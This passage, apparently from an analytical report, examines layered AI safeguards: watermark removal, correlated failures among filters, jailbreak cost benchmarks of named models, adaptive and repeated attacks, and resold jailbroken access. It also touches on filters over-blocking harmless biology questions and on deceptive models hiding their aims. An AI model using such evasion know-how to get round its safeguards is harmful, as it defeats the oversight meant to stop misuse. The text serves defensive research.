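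The code's signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make checking simpler. They can agree on a standard way to send queries to the right detector, run a shared detector, put a public "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use, or choose another solution that works comparably well. A signpost would save work and reduce false alarms, because most detectors would never have to run. But it would also give attackers another mark to copy or remove, and they could check whether they had removed it because it is publicly readable. A draft of the code made a publicly readable watermark compulsory for images, audio and video, but the final version makes it one of the options.

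### Pictures that nobody marked

As with text, combining marks doesn't help if the generator doesn't add any. Suppose 80% of AI-generated pictures come from systems that mark their output, and at least one mark survives in 90% of those. A detector then misses 28% of AI-generated pictures. Raising the survival rate to 99% would reduce that only to about 21%, because 20% of the pictures never had a mark.

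Many of the generators that add no mark are open-weight models. The code encourages developers to build the watermark into the model, which makes it harder to leave out than a separate marking step, but someone with the weights can still retrain the model to remove it. For systems under open-source licences, the code's ban on removing metadata becomes a recommendation in the documentation. The duty to label deepfakes visibly applies to organisations and to individuals acting professionally, but not to someone who makes a fake video for personal purposes.

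The code allows companies to offer forensic detection, which looks for signs of AI generation in content without marks. The code's drafters made it optional because they didn't consider the technology mature enough to meet the legal requirements. Gowal and colleagues add that such detectors usually can't establish which system made a picture, and expect this to get harder as generators improve.

An unmarked picture may therefore be a genuine photograph, an AI image that has lost its marks, or an AI image that never had any. C2PA partly addresses this by letting cameras sign photographs when they take them. A valid signature from a trusted camera is good evidence that a picture is real, even if many generators don't mark their images. But most cameras don't sign their photographs, and a platform that strips the metadata from AI videos will strip it from genuine ones too.

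## Whether separate layers fail separately: the 27-program experiment and the arithmetic of layers

Europe's code requires two marks on a picture because either one may fail, and companies that host chatbots combine refusal training, filters and account monitoring for the same reason. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests, and a request causes harm only if all three miss it. If they fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by another, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the requests, or 0.1%. To match that with a single safeguard, a developer would have to cut its miss rate by a factor of 100.

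The advantage grows quickly with more layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together once in ten billion cases, far less often than a single safeguard with a 1% failure rate. Layering is attractive for AI because nobody knows how to build a nearly perfect safeguard, but companies already have several mediocre ones.

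But if the ten safeguards always fail on the same cases, the whole set fails 10% of the time and nine of them are useless. Real safeguards lie somewhere between these extremes. Software engineers faced the same question decades ago, and some tested it.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Engineers who build aircraft and railway signals sometimes have several teams write the same program separately. The versions run side by side, and if they disagree, the system accepts the majority's answer or switches to a safe state. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Reliability estimates for such systems assumed that separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment that tested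 this assumption.

Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been run on several million tests in an earlier project.

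Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst failed only about 1% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests, but this happened on 1,255. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so they can't all be explained by students at the same university learning the same bad habits. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed all of them too. The Irvine program failed fewer than one test in 1,000 overall, so if the two had failed independently, we would expect less than one shared failure.

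The students worked independently but found the same parts of the problem difficult. For instance, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form. If they do, the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, depending on which point is in the middle, and more than one student forgot about 180. Mistakes like this matter only in unusual cases, so the programs passed the 200 acceptance tests despite them. Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may catch careless slips that only one person makes but miss subtle ones that many people make. If so, testing could improve each program while making the remaining failures more alike.

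The experiment covered one problem, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment sharply, and the researchers responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The researchers claimed only that multiplying the failure rates makes a system look more reliable than it is, not that extra versions were useless. According to a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), *Modelling software design diversity*, groups of three of these programs that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some groups of three were considerably worse than some of the single programs.

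Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they failed independently. Programs written in different languages by agents from different companies often failed on exactly the same tests. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

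Voting also helped here, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. But the groups that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, close to that worst case of 419. Voting had removed nearly all the mistakes that only one program made, but not the mistakes that programs shared.

### Why separate work doesn't produce separate failures

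Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained that this can happen even when the programmers have no contact, because some inputs are harder than others. Let *θ* be the chance that a layer fails on a particular input. If a thousand teams built the layer by the same method, *θ* would be the share of them whose layer failed on that input.

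Suppose that two teams build a layer each. On any one input, the chance that both layers fail is *θ*². Averaged over all inputs, this is

*E*(*θ*²) = (*Eθ*)² + Var(*θ*)

where *Eθ* is the average of *θ*, and Var(*θ*) is its variance, which measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs. Anyone who assumes independence calculates only (*Eθ*)² and leaves out the variance. Since a variance can't be negative, that assumption never overestimates the risk for layers of this kind. It is exactly right only if every input is equally hard.

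The missing term can be much larger than the one people calculate. Suppose that a tenth of harmful requests are hard to recognise, and that a filter misses 82% of those and 2% of the rest. Overall it misses

0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.1

or 10%, like the safeguards at the start of this section. A second filter, built separately by the same method, also misses 10%. But both miss

0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 0.0676

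or 6.8%, and not the 1% that independence would give. The second filter stops only about a third of what the first one lets through. When the first filter misses a request, the request is probably one of the hard ones, and so the second filter misses it 68% of the time.

These figures apply to requests that arrive at random. An attacker who has learned which requests are hard will send only those, and both filters miss 67% of them.

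| Number of filters | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a hard tenth | All miss, if the attacker sends only hard requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 82% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.8% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.5% | 55% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.4% | 14% |

Adding filters keeps helping, but far more slowly than the usual argument for layers suggests. With three filters, random requests get past all of them 55 times as often as they would if the filters failed independently.

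Even this may be too optimistic for AI safeguards, because the formula assumes that the two layers have nothing in common except the difficulty of the inputs. Two classifiers fine-tuned from the same model on the same synthetic examples have much more in common. In the extreme case, two identical classifiers miss the same 10% of random requests, so the second adds nothing.

One advantage of safeguards over the voting programs is that a single layer can usually block a request without the others' agreement. If three of these filters decided by majority vote, they would miss 91% of the hard requests, more than one filter alone would, because most of the filters are wrong on those requests.

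The formula is more useful for explaining the problem than for measuring it. Finding *θ* for a real filter would require building many versions of it separately and testing them all on the same inputs, which no company is likely to pay for.

### Layers that differ on purpose

Nothing forces a developer to build both layers the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to layers built by different methods, A and B, which may find different inputs hard. The chance that both fail is then

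*E*(*θ*_A *θ*_B) = *Eθ*_A × *Eθ*_B + Cov(*θ*_A, *θ*_B)

The last term is the covariance. It is positive if inputs that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. If the covariance is zero, multiplying the two failure rates gives the probability that both layers fail. If it is negative, the layers fail together less often than independent layers would.

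The same filter as before can be paired with one that also misses 82% of a tenth of requests and 2% of the rest, but has trouble with a different tenth. Each filter still misses 10% overall, and only 0.36% of requests get past both, which is better than the 1% for independent filters. An attacker who sends only requests that are hard for one of the filters succeeds 1.6% of the time, down from 67% when both filters have trouble with the same tenth.

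A crude check can therefore add more protection than a second good filter. If a developer already has the first filter, adding another of the same kind reduces the share of harmful requests missed from 10% to 6.8%. Adding a crude check that misses 40% of harmful requests, whether hard or easy, would reduce it to 4%. On the hard requests, this check would cut an attacker's success rate from 82% to 33%. The best candidates are checks that don't use the content of the request, such as verifying the customer's identity or controlling the sale of laboratory materials.

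Some of the combinations described earlier seem to benefit in this way, such as Anthropic's probe with its separate classifier, and fingerprints with watermarks.

But Littlewood and colleagues warn against assuming that two layers are as good as independent ones just because they look different. They saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application, and thought positive covariance more likely. Two methods are also rarely equally reliable. If method B is much less reliable than method A, two layers of A can be safer than one of each.

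Keeping teams apart can also make mistakes more likely. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because it would have restricted communication between the software engineers and the engineers responsible for the whole system, and that communication was an important protection against mistakes. A company that barred the designers of its two filters from talking to each other would run a similar risk.

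Attackers deliberately look for inputs that are hard for both filters, a problem the flight-control engineers didn't have with weather. Someone who knows one disguise that fools filter A and another that fools filter B can try to combine them in a single request, so the set of inputs that are hard for both may grow after the developer has measured it.

The safest course is to test the layers together, but this requires many tests. A system that fails with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row. To be 99% confident that it fails no more than once in 1,000 cases, testers need about 4,600 consecutive tests without a failure. For one in 10,000, they need about 46,000. Engineers completed a test of this kind on the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. For Dung and Mai's one in ten billion, testers would need about 46 billion.

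Butler and Finelli therefore argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. The tests must also resemble real use, but nobody can draw a representative sample of next year's jailbreaks, so we can't estimate how often they will succeed the way a nuclear engineer estimates how often a pump will fail.

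### Do AI systems find the same cases hard?

Many AI safeguards are themselves language models, so it matters whether different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

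Models from the same company made the same mistakes more often. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Replacing two weak filters with two strong ones may therefore make each filter fail less often but reduce the benefit of using both.

This evidence is indirect, because Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and the figures don't show how often that happens. A filter either blocks a request or lets it through, so two filters that both miss a request automatically make the same mistake. The number that matters for filters is therefore how often both miss the same request.

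*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether failures are independent. On 1.6% of the test's legal questions, all 15 models were wrong. If 15 models failed independently and each got half the questions wrong, all of them would be wrong on only 0.003%. A majority vote of the 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because the models that failed usually chose the same wrong answer.

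Disagreement is less of a problem for filters than for these voting models. When 15 models give different answers about Colombian law, a user can't tell which answer is right. A provider can block a request that any one filter flags, without working out which filter is right, if it is willing to accept the false positives.

Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake. The effect was stronger for models from the judge's own company. Detecting dangerous content is a different task from grading answers, but the result gives companies a reason to test carefully any filter built from their own chatbot.

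Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around Vicuna, a small, older open-weight model. The safeguards included a filter made from another language model, two probes that read Vicuna's activations, and a check for unnatural text. An automated attack then tried to obtain answers to 100 harmful requests, adapting to each safeguard in turn.

Without any safeguard, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. The language-model filter reduced this to 3%, and one other safeguard reduced it to 65%. The remaining five made no clear difference, so this attacker faced little more than one effective layer out of seven. Against a second type of attack, the same filter let 19% through.

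The researchers then checked whether the weaker safeguards failed on the same requests. For pairs of safeguards that didn't include the strong filter, the average correlation was 0.585, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical failures. A correlation this high can arise without shared weaknesses, since two separate runs of the attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62. Some requests were easier to get answered than others, and allowing for this removed 71% of the association between safeguards.

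This is roughly what Eckhardt and Lee's theory would predict, with the correlation coming mostly from some requests being harder to block than others. The match isn't exact, because the attack used a different prompt against each safeguard. The correlation therefore shows that the safeguards tended to fail on the same harmful requests, not that one prompt would get past both. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked combined safeguards, the attack succeeded more often than expected from the separate measurements, where they had enough data to tell. They repeated the study on a second small model, but its stronger refusal training made the attack succeed too rarely for precise estimates. Their percentages are not estimates for current commercial systems.

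Dung and Mai looked for shared failures at an earlier stage, among techniques for training AI systems to behave safely. They judged which of seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in the model's abilities, might cause each of seven techniques to fail. The techniques that are cheap and fit easily into current practice shared almost all their weaknesses. For example, training on people's ratings and training on another AI's ratings both work badly if judging an answer is no easier than producing it. Refusal training commonly uses such ratings, so a company that adds AI ratings to human ones may gain less protection than it expects.

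Some pairs looked more promising, such as debate and representation engineering, which cover some of each other's weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, which might expose a model that was hiding its aims. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly and doesn't depend on a judge, but a deceptive model might get round it. All but one of the seven techniques could still fail if a model learned something dangerous from its safety training.

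Dung and Mai, two philosophically minded researchers, judged which failures are possible without estimating their probabilities, and they call the analysis exploratory. It mostly concerns models that might cause harm on their own initiative, and only partly people who misuse them. Its practical advice is that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails under different conditions from the others to one that fails less often but under the same conditions. That advice also applies to misuse, and it agrees with the example of the crude check above.

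### Repeated tries

All the percentages so far describe a single attempt, but attackers can try again. At the 4.4% success rate from Anthropic's automated tests of its 2025 classifiers, ten independent attempts would give a 36% chance of at least one success, and 20 would give 59%. A filter that stops 95% of attempts may therefore not stop an attacker who keeps trying. Bengio and colleagues report a higher figure for ten tries, about half, but for different attacks on different systems.

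A limit on the number of tries therefore works as another layer. Halving the tries from 20 to ten reduces the attacker's chance of success from 59% to 36%, and so does halving the filter's failure rate to 2.2% with 20 tries. If the provider closes an account after three suspicious requests, the chance falls to about 13%. For most companies, closing accounts sooner is probably easier than building a classifier that is several times better.

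An attacker can get around the limit by opening new accounts, and no limit applies to a model that runs on the attacker's own computer. The provider can also count only the attempts that it notices. If a disguise makes failed attempts look like innocent questions, the attacker never reaches the limit, so this layer misses some of the same attacks as the filter.

It is also doubtful that repeated tries are independent, but here assuming independence can overstate the attacker's chance of success. Suppose that one request in 20 succeeds 60% of the time and the others 1.5% of the time. The average is still 4.4% per attempt. But if an attacker picks one request at random and repeats it 20 times, the chance of at least one success is about 30%, rather than the 59% that independence would give, because most requests remain hard when repeated. Differences in difficulty make both extra layers and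 simple repetition less useful.

Skilled attackers, however, learn from each failure, so their later tries are better than their earlier ones. This may be why the full successes in Anthropic's public demonstration all came near the end. The formula for independent tries can't account for this improvement.

### How false positives add up

False positives add up across filters, as they do across watermark detectors. Filters that fail alike are a poor defence, but together they block fewer harmless requests than filters that fail independently. Three filters that each block 1% of harmless requests together block almost 3% if their mistakes are independent, and only 1% if they all make the same mistakes.

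Developers shouldn't rely on this calculation either. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from separate measurements of their seven safeguards that the full set would refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but it refused 83%. One possible reason is that some of the safeguards alter the request or the instructions, which changes what the others process. The rate in everyday use would presumably be much lower, because some of the test requests were harmless counterparts of harmful ones.

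A cascade limits the problem because it blocks a request only when both classifiers flag it, but it also misses more harmful requests. The table below compares the two arrangements for a pair of filters that each miss 10% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. The columns for shared difficulty assume the same hard tenth of harmful requests as before. They also assume that 1% of harmless requests are about biology, and that each filter wrongly flags half of those and 0.5% of the rest.

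| Rule for blocking | Harmful missed, independent | Harmful missed, shared difficulty | Harmless blocked, independent | Harmless blocked, shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either filter can block | 1% | 6.8% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Both must flag (cascade) | 19% | 13.2% | 0.01% | 0.25% |

Developers set the first stage's threshold so low because no company would accept a cascade that missed 13% of harmful requests if one of its filters alone missed 10%. The cascade then misses only slightly more harmful requests than the second stage would alone, and it can never block more harmless requests than that stage would.

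Shared difficulty weakens this benefit as well. If its stages made mistakes independently, the cascade in the table would wrongly block 100 harmless requests in a million, but it blocks about 2,500. Nearly all of these are about biology, so biologists would still have a quarter of their questions blocked.

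## Layered safeguards under test: the 2026 comparison of four leading models

Companies mostly test their layered safeguards themselves, each with its own attacks and definition of success. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge such safeguards or compare them between models. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same set of attacks against four leading models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

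### One set of attacks

The test in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) covered five domains, with 72 harmful requests in each: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical requests, with no stated motive, for information that would itself be dangerous. Outside experts reviewed these. The other half were simpler and plainly harmful.

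The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. More than 100 million combinations are possible, so the team drew 1,000 at random. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The random combinations represent an attacker who has the software but no particular skill.

Testing every combination on every request and model would have taken more than two million conversations, so the team first tried each combination on only eight requests per domain. If a combination worked on at least half of them, the team tried it on 24 new requests, and if it passed that round, on all 72. The team counted a combination as a universal jailbreak for a model and domain if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72.

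Automated judges counted an answer as a successful attack only if it was helpful, addressed the request and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. The judges agreed with human reviewers on 89% of 600 answers. They wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. Neither the judges nor the reviewers checked whether the instructions would work, so the results measure how often safeguards failed, not how much an attacker would have gained.

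### Putting a price on a jailbreak

FAR.AI's headline figure is the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which is about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also made a second estimate. It imagines someone who works through the combinations in random order, tries each on a few requests, and pays for a full test only if it looks promising:

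expected cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one works

The calculation also adjusts for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one trick expose a model less than ten different tricks do. By this estimate, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini, depending on the domain. The two methods rank the models in the same order but rank the domains differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cyberattacks as Grok's weakest domain, at $24, while the second estimate puts it as the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed.

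When a search finds no working combination, testers can't calculate the average cost of finding one, but they can calculate a lower bound. If a share *p* of all combinations work, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is (1 − *p*)^1000, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 3 combinations in 1,000 work, so an attacker choosing at random should expect to try more than 330. Multiplying that number by the cost of each test gives FAR.AI's lower bound of about $14,200.

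This figure depends on the size of the random search and shouldn't be read as the price of breaking the model. It is the same for every model and domain where the search found nothing, so it can't be used to rank them. A larger search that also found nothing would have raised it without any change in the safeguards. The figure also applies only to someone choosing at random from FAR.AI's own collection, and a skilled attacker with a new idea might spend much less.

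### Two strong models and two weak ones

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one at random | $58 | $278 | over $14,000 | over $14,000 |
| Harmful requests answered without a jailbreak, of 360 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

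Skill made a large difference against the weaker models, Grok and Gemini. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Both kinds of attack did best in the same domains, which suggests that experience mostly helped the expert exploit the same weaknesses more efficiently.

The last row shows that a model's responses to plain requests are a poor guide to its safety. The team put each request to each model ten times without a jailbreak. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered only one of the 360, so they would have looked equally safe on this test alone.

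Newer models weren't always harder to break. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology, where the expert had found ten on Grok 4.3, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the older models from Anthropic and OpenAI, had none.

### How much of this is due to layers?

Timm and colleagues attribute the strong results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. That is plausible, but a comparison of four companies can't separate the effect of these safeguards from differences in how the companies train their models, how much they spend on security and how many harmless requests they are willing to block.

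Comparing domains within one model is more informative because the company stays the same. The team recorded how often each provider's system blocked a plain harmful request before the model answered. The table averages the two sets of requests and adds the second cost estimate.

| Domain | Grok: blocked | Grok: cost | Gemini: blocked | Gemini: cost | GPT-5.6 Sol: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
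| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 1% | $307 | 1% |
| Biological | 82% | over $14,000 | 99% | over $14,000 | 90% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | $136 | 0% | $393 | 11% |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 | 8% |
| Cyber | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 | 88% |

Google's system blocked nearly all the biology requests and almost nothing else, and biology was the only domain in which random search found no universal jailbreak on Gemini. The same was true of Grok. This is good evidence for screening, since the two weakest models in the test resisted the search in the one domain where a separate layer usually blocked requests.

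Other entries in the table complicate this. Grok's system blocked 39% of chemistry requests, yet chemistry was the domain where Grok was easiest to break. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks in chemistry, although OpenAI's system blocked only about 1% of plain chemistry requests. Something else must have protected it, such as refusal training or a check on the answers.

The biology result also depends on the judges, which missed a third of the real successes in that domain. A combination that worked on every biology request could therefore score too low to count as universal (67% if the judges missed a third of the successes for every combination). The miss rate wasn't that uniform, because the expert's ten biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 did pass. Still, finding no universal combination in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cyber, where the judges missed only 11%.

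The leaderboard counts only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would come first. Anthropic's system blocked 100% of the plain harmful requests in all five domains. The test took place two weeks after Fable 5 returned from its recall with an even stricter filter. Some of the system's strong result may come from a filter so strict that it also blocks harmless requests.

Such settings also change after release. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio regularly puts the same biology questions to models from ten developers. In its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November. FAR.AI's results come from two weeks of testing in June and July, and the companies may have changed their safeguards since.

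The best way to measure what a layer contributes is to switch it off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such a test on a newer OpenAI model, which was asked to help evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. OpenAI's system blocked every request with all safeguards on. When the biology classifiers were off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of requests, although earlier pre-release models had refused everything without them.

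The classifiers blocked every request that the model itself had wrongly failed to refuse, so a test of the full system alone would have found nothing wrong. A company that tests only its complete system could easily lose a layer without noticing. The failure would have mattered if someone had got past the classifiers, or if OpenAI had turned them off for a trusted customer. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version of the model that refused every request without the classifiers.

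### Attackers who adapt

FAR.AI left out attacks that adjust to a model's responses, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The omitted attacks include the automated one AISI used against Constitutional Classifiers in February.

Earlier work shows how much this omission could matter. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested an openly available pipeline of two filters on a set of especially harmful requests. The pipeline completely stopped ordinary attacks but failed 71% of the time against an attack aimed at each layer in turn.

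In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) measured the effect of letting an attacker try again. They defended two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, without retraining them. One input defence reminds the model of its safety rules, and another marks the user's message as data rather than instructions. The layered defence uses both, then has the model reread its answer in a fresh context and replace it with a refusal if it looks harmful.

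The table shows how many of 300 harmful requests succeeded, first with one fixed prompt each and then when another language model could try up to ten times.

| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompt | Qwen, ten tries | Llama, fixed prompt | Llama, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Marking the message as data | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
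| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered defence did best throughout, though its lead over the safety reminder on Llama was not statistically significant with ten tries. On Qwen, almost half of the requests eventually got through it. The attacker's gains over successive tries came mostly from repetition rather than from learning from the model's replies. In a sample of 100 requests, an attacker who never saw the replies still beat the layered defence on 41, compared with 48 for one who did.

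Ten fully independent tries at the fixed-prompt rates would have produced success rates of about 64% on Qwen and 34% on Llama, well above the measured figures. That gap is to be expected if some requests stay hard no matter how often the attacker repeats them.

The experiment also supports choosing layers that work differently. With fixed prompts on Qwen, adding the second input defence to the first lowered the attack success rate by only about two points, to 18.3%. Adding the check on the answer lowered it to 9.7%. Both input defences rely on the model obeying an extra instruction, so an attack that makes it ignore one may well make it ignore the other. With ten tries, 73% of the requests that got past the marking defence also got past the reminder. The reminder failed on 60% of requests overall, so the overlap was moderately larger than chance would produce.

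Bayoumi and colleagues had first tried a design that was cheaper to run, a cascade in which a classifier decided which requests needed protection. A cascade is weak when its first stage misses too many harmful requests, and here the classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful requests safe and passed them on undefended. Those 116 requests accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

The final design wrongly refused more requests. On 250 harmless prompts worded to look dangerous, refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The input defences caused most of them, so it might be better for a developer to keep the check on the answer and drop some of the other defences. How well that check works depends on the model, because each model judges its own answers. The models tested are small and date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about commercial systems.

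The results on Llama show that leaderboards can mislead. The two input defences looked equally good against fixed prompts, but one failed almost twice as often as the other with ten tries. FAR.AI's gap between zero and hundreds of universal jailbreaks is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but its test can't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would hold up better against an attacker who adapts.

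Contests with human attackers fill part of the gap. The security company Gray Swan ran one on 24 models from 16 to 27 November 2026. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with attackers succeeding in 0.3% of attempts, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker making 20 of them would have a 6% chance of at least one success against GPT-6.1 Terra and a 91% chance against Nemotron. A single success is much easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak, so these nonzero rates don't contradict FAR.AI's zeros.

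### Hours of expert work

The 40-fold rise that AISI reported in the effort needed for a universal jailbreak was from about ten minutes for the first model to more than seven hours for the second, according to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of AISI's team (Davies, 2025).

Davies calls this a rough measure, and it could mislead in either direction. The team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes leave out the time needed to invent one. But the attackers had improved by the time they faced the second model, so the seven hours understate how hard it was to break.

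The average also hides large differences. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with a narrow set of biological requests, but only ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Between companies, times ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the gains to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers, rather than to models becoming more intelligent. In a contest AISI ran with Gray Swan, differences in general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance to attack. This fits FAR.AI's results, in which the resistance of leading models of the same generation ranged from very weak to very strong.

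Later results are harder to read as a single trend. Breaking Anthropic's exchange classifier took 100 hours, which suggests further progress, but automated attacks such as AISI's make expert hours a less useful measure, because a specialist can build a tool once and let it run. Davies expected attacks to keep getting more sophisticated as defences improved.

If a specialist's time costs $200 an hour, seven hours cost $1,400, about a tenth of the $14,200 that a random search would supposedly need according to FAR.AI's bound. The times come from older models, so this isn't an estimate for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but it shows why the bound shouldn't reassure anyone worried about skilled attackers.

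### When a blocked attacker goes elsewhere

An attacker has to get past every layer of a model's safeguards, but only needs to do this with one company's model. FAR.AI's main argument is therefore that overall security depends heavily on the weakest capable models people can access.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Let *b* be the share of attackers whom a developer's safeguards block. Let *s* be the share of those blocked who then get help from another model, and *u* how useful that help is compared with what they wanted, from 0 to 1. The share of harmful help that the safeguards prevent is

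*b*(1 − *su*)

Once a developer's layered safeguards are good, the help attackers can get from other companies' models matters more than further improvements. If a developer blocks 98% of attackers, and half of those blocked get equally good help from another company's model, the safeguards prevent 49% of the harmful help. Blocking 99.8% of attackers would raise that to 49.9%, but if the other model were half as useful, the original safeguards would prevent 73.5%.

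Moving to another model can be easy. In August 2026, Todd reported in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* on Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot marketed to criminals. Research by the security company ThreatDown found that the service was reselling jailbroken access to Grok on the open web. Its customers don't need to know how to jailbreak a model, so measures such as expert hours barely reflect the obstacles they face.

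Open-weight models are another option. FAR.AI used a jailbroken version of one, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to build its own test. The team collected the model's answers to the test's requests and used them to draw up the checklists of harmful details. Nobody verified that the answers were accurate, but they were detailed enough to serve as a marking standard.

How much capability an attacker loses by switching to an open-weight model is less certain. In August 2025 OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* described an attempt to train the company's open-weight model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Even after that training, the model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company considered below its "High" level of biological risk. Open models have advanced a great deal since then. AISI's more recent estimate is that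 they lag closed models in hacking by four to seven months, and in July 2026 AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, still trailed the leading closed US models at hacking.

A company with the world's most capable model gets the most from its safeguards, because attackers who switch to another model get less help. That advantage shrinks as competitors catch up, unless they add safeguards too. Switching is also least attractive in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models FAR.AI tested. An attacker there would have to find a better jailbreak or accept a weaker model.

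Not everyone who is blocked will switch to another service. Someone acting on impulse may give up, and each new service takes time to try and creates another chance of being noticed. An organised group is much more likely to persist, so a developer's layered safeguards probably protect best against casual misuse, as watermarks do.

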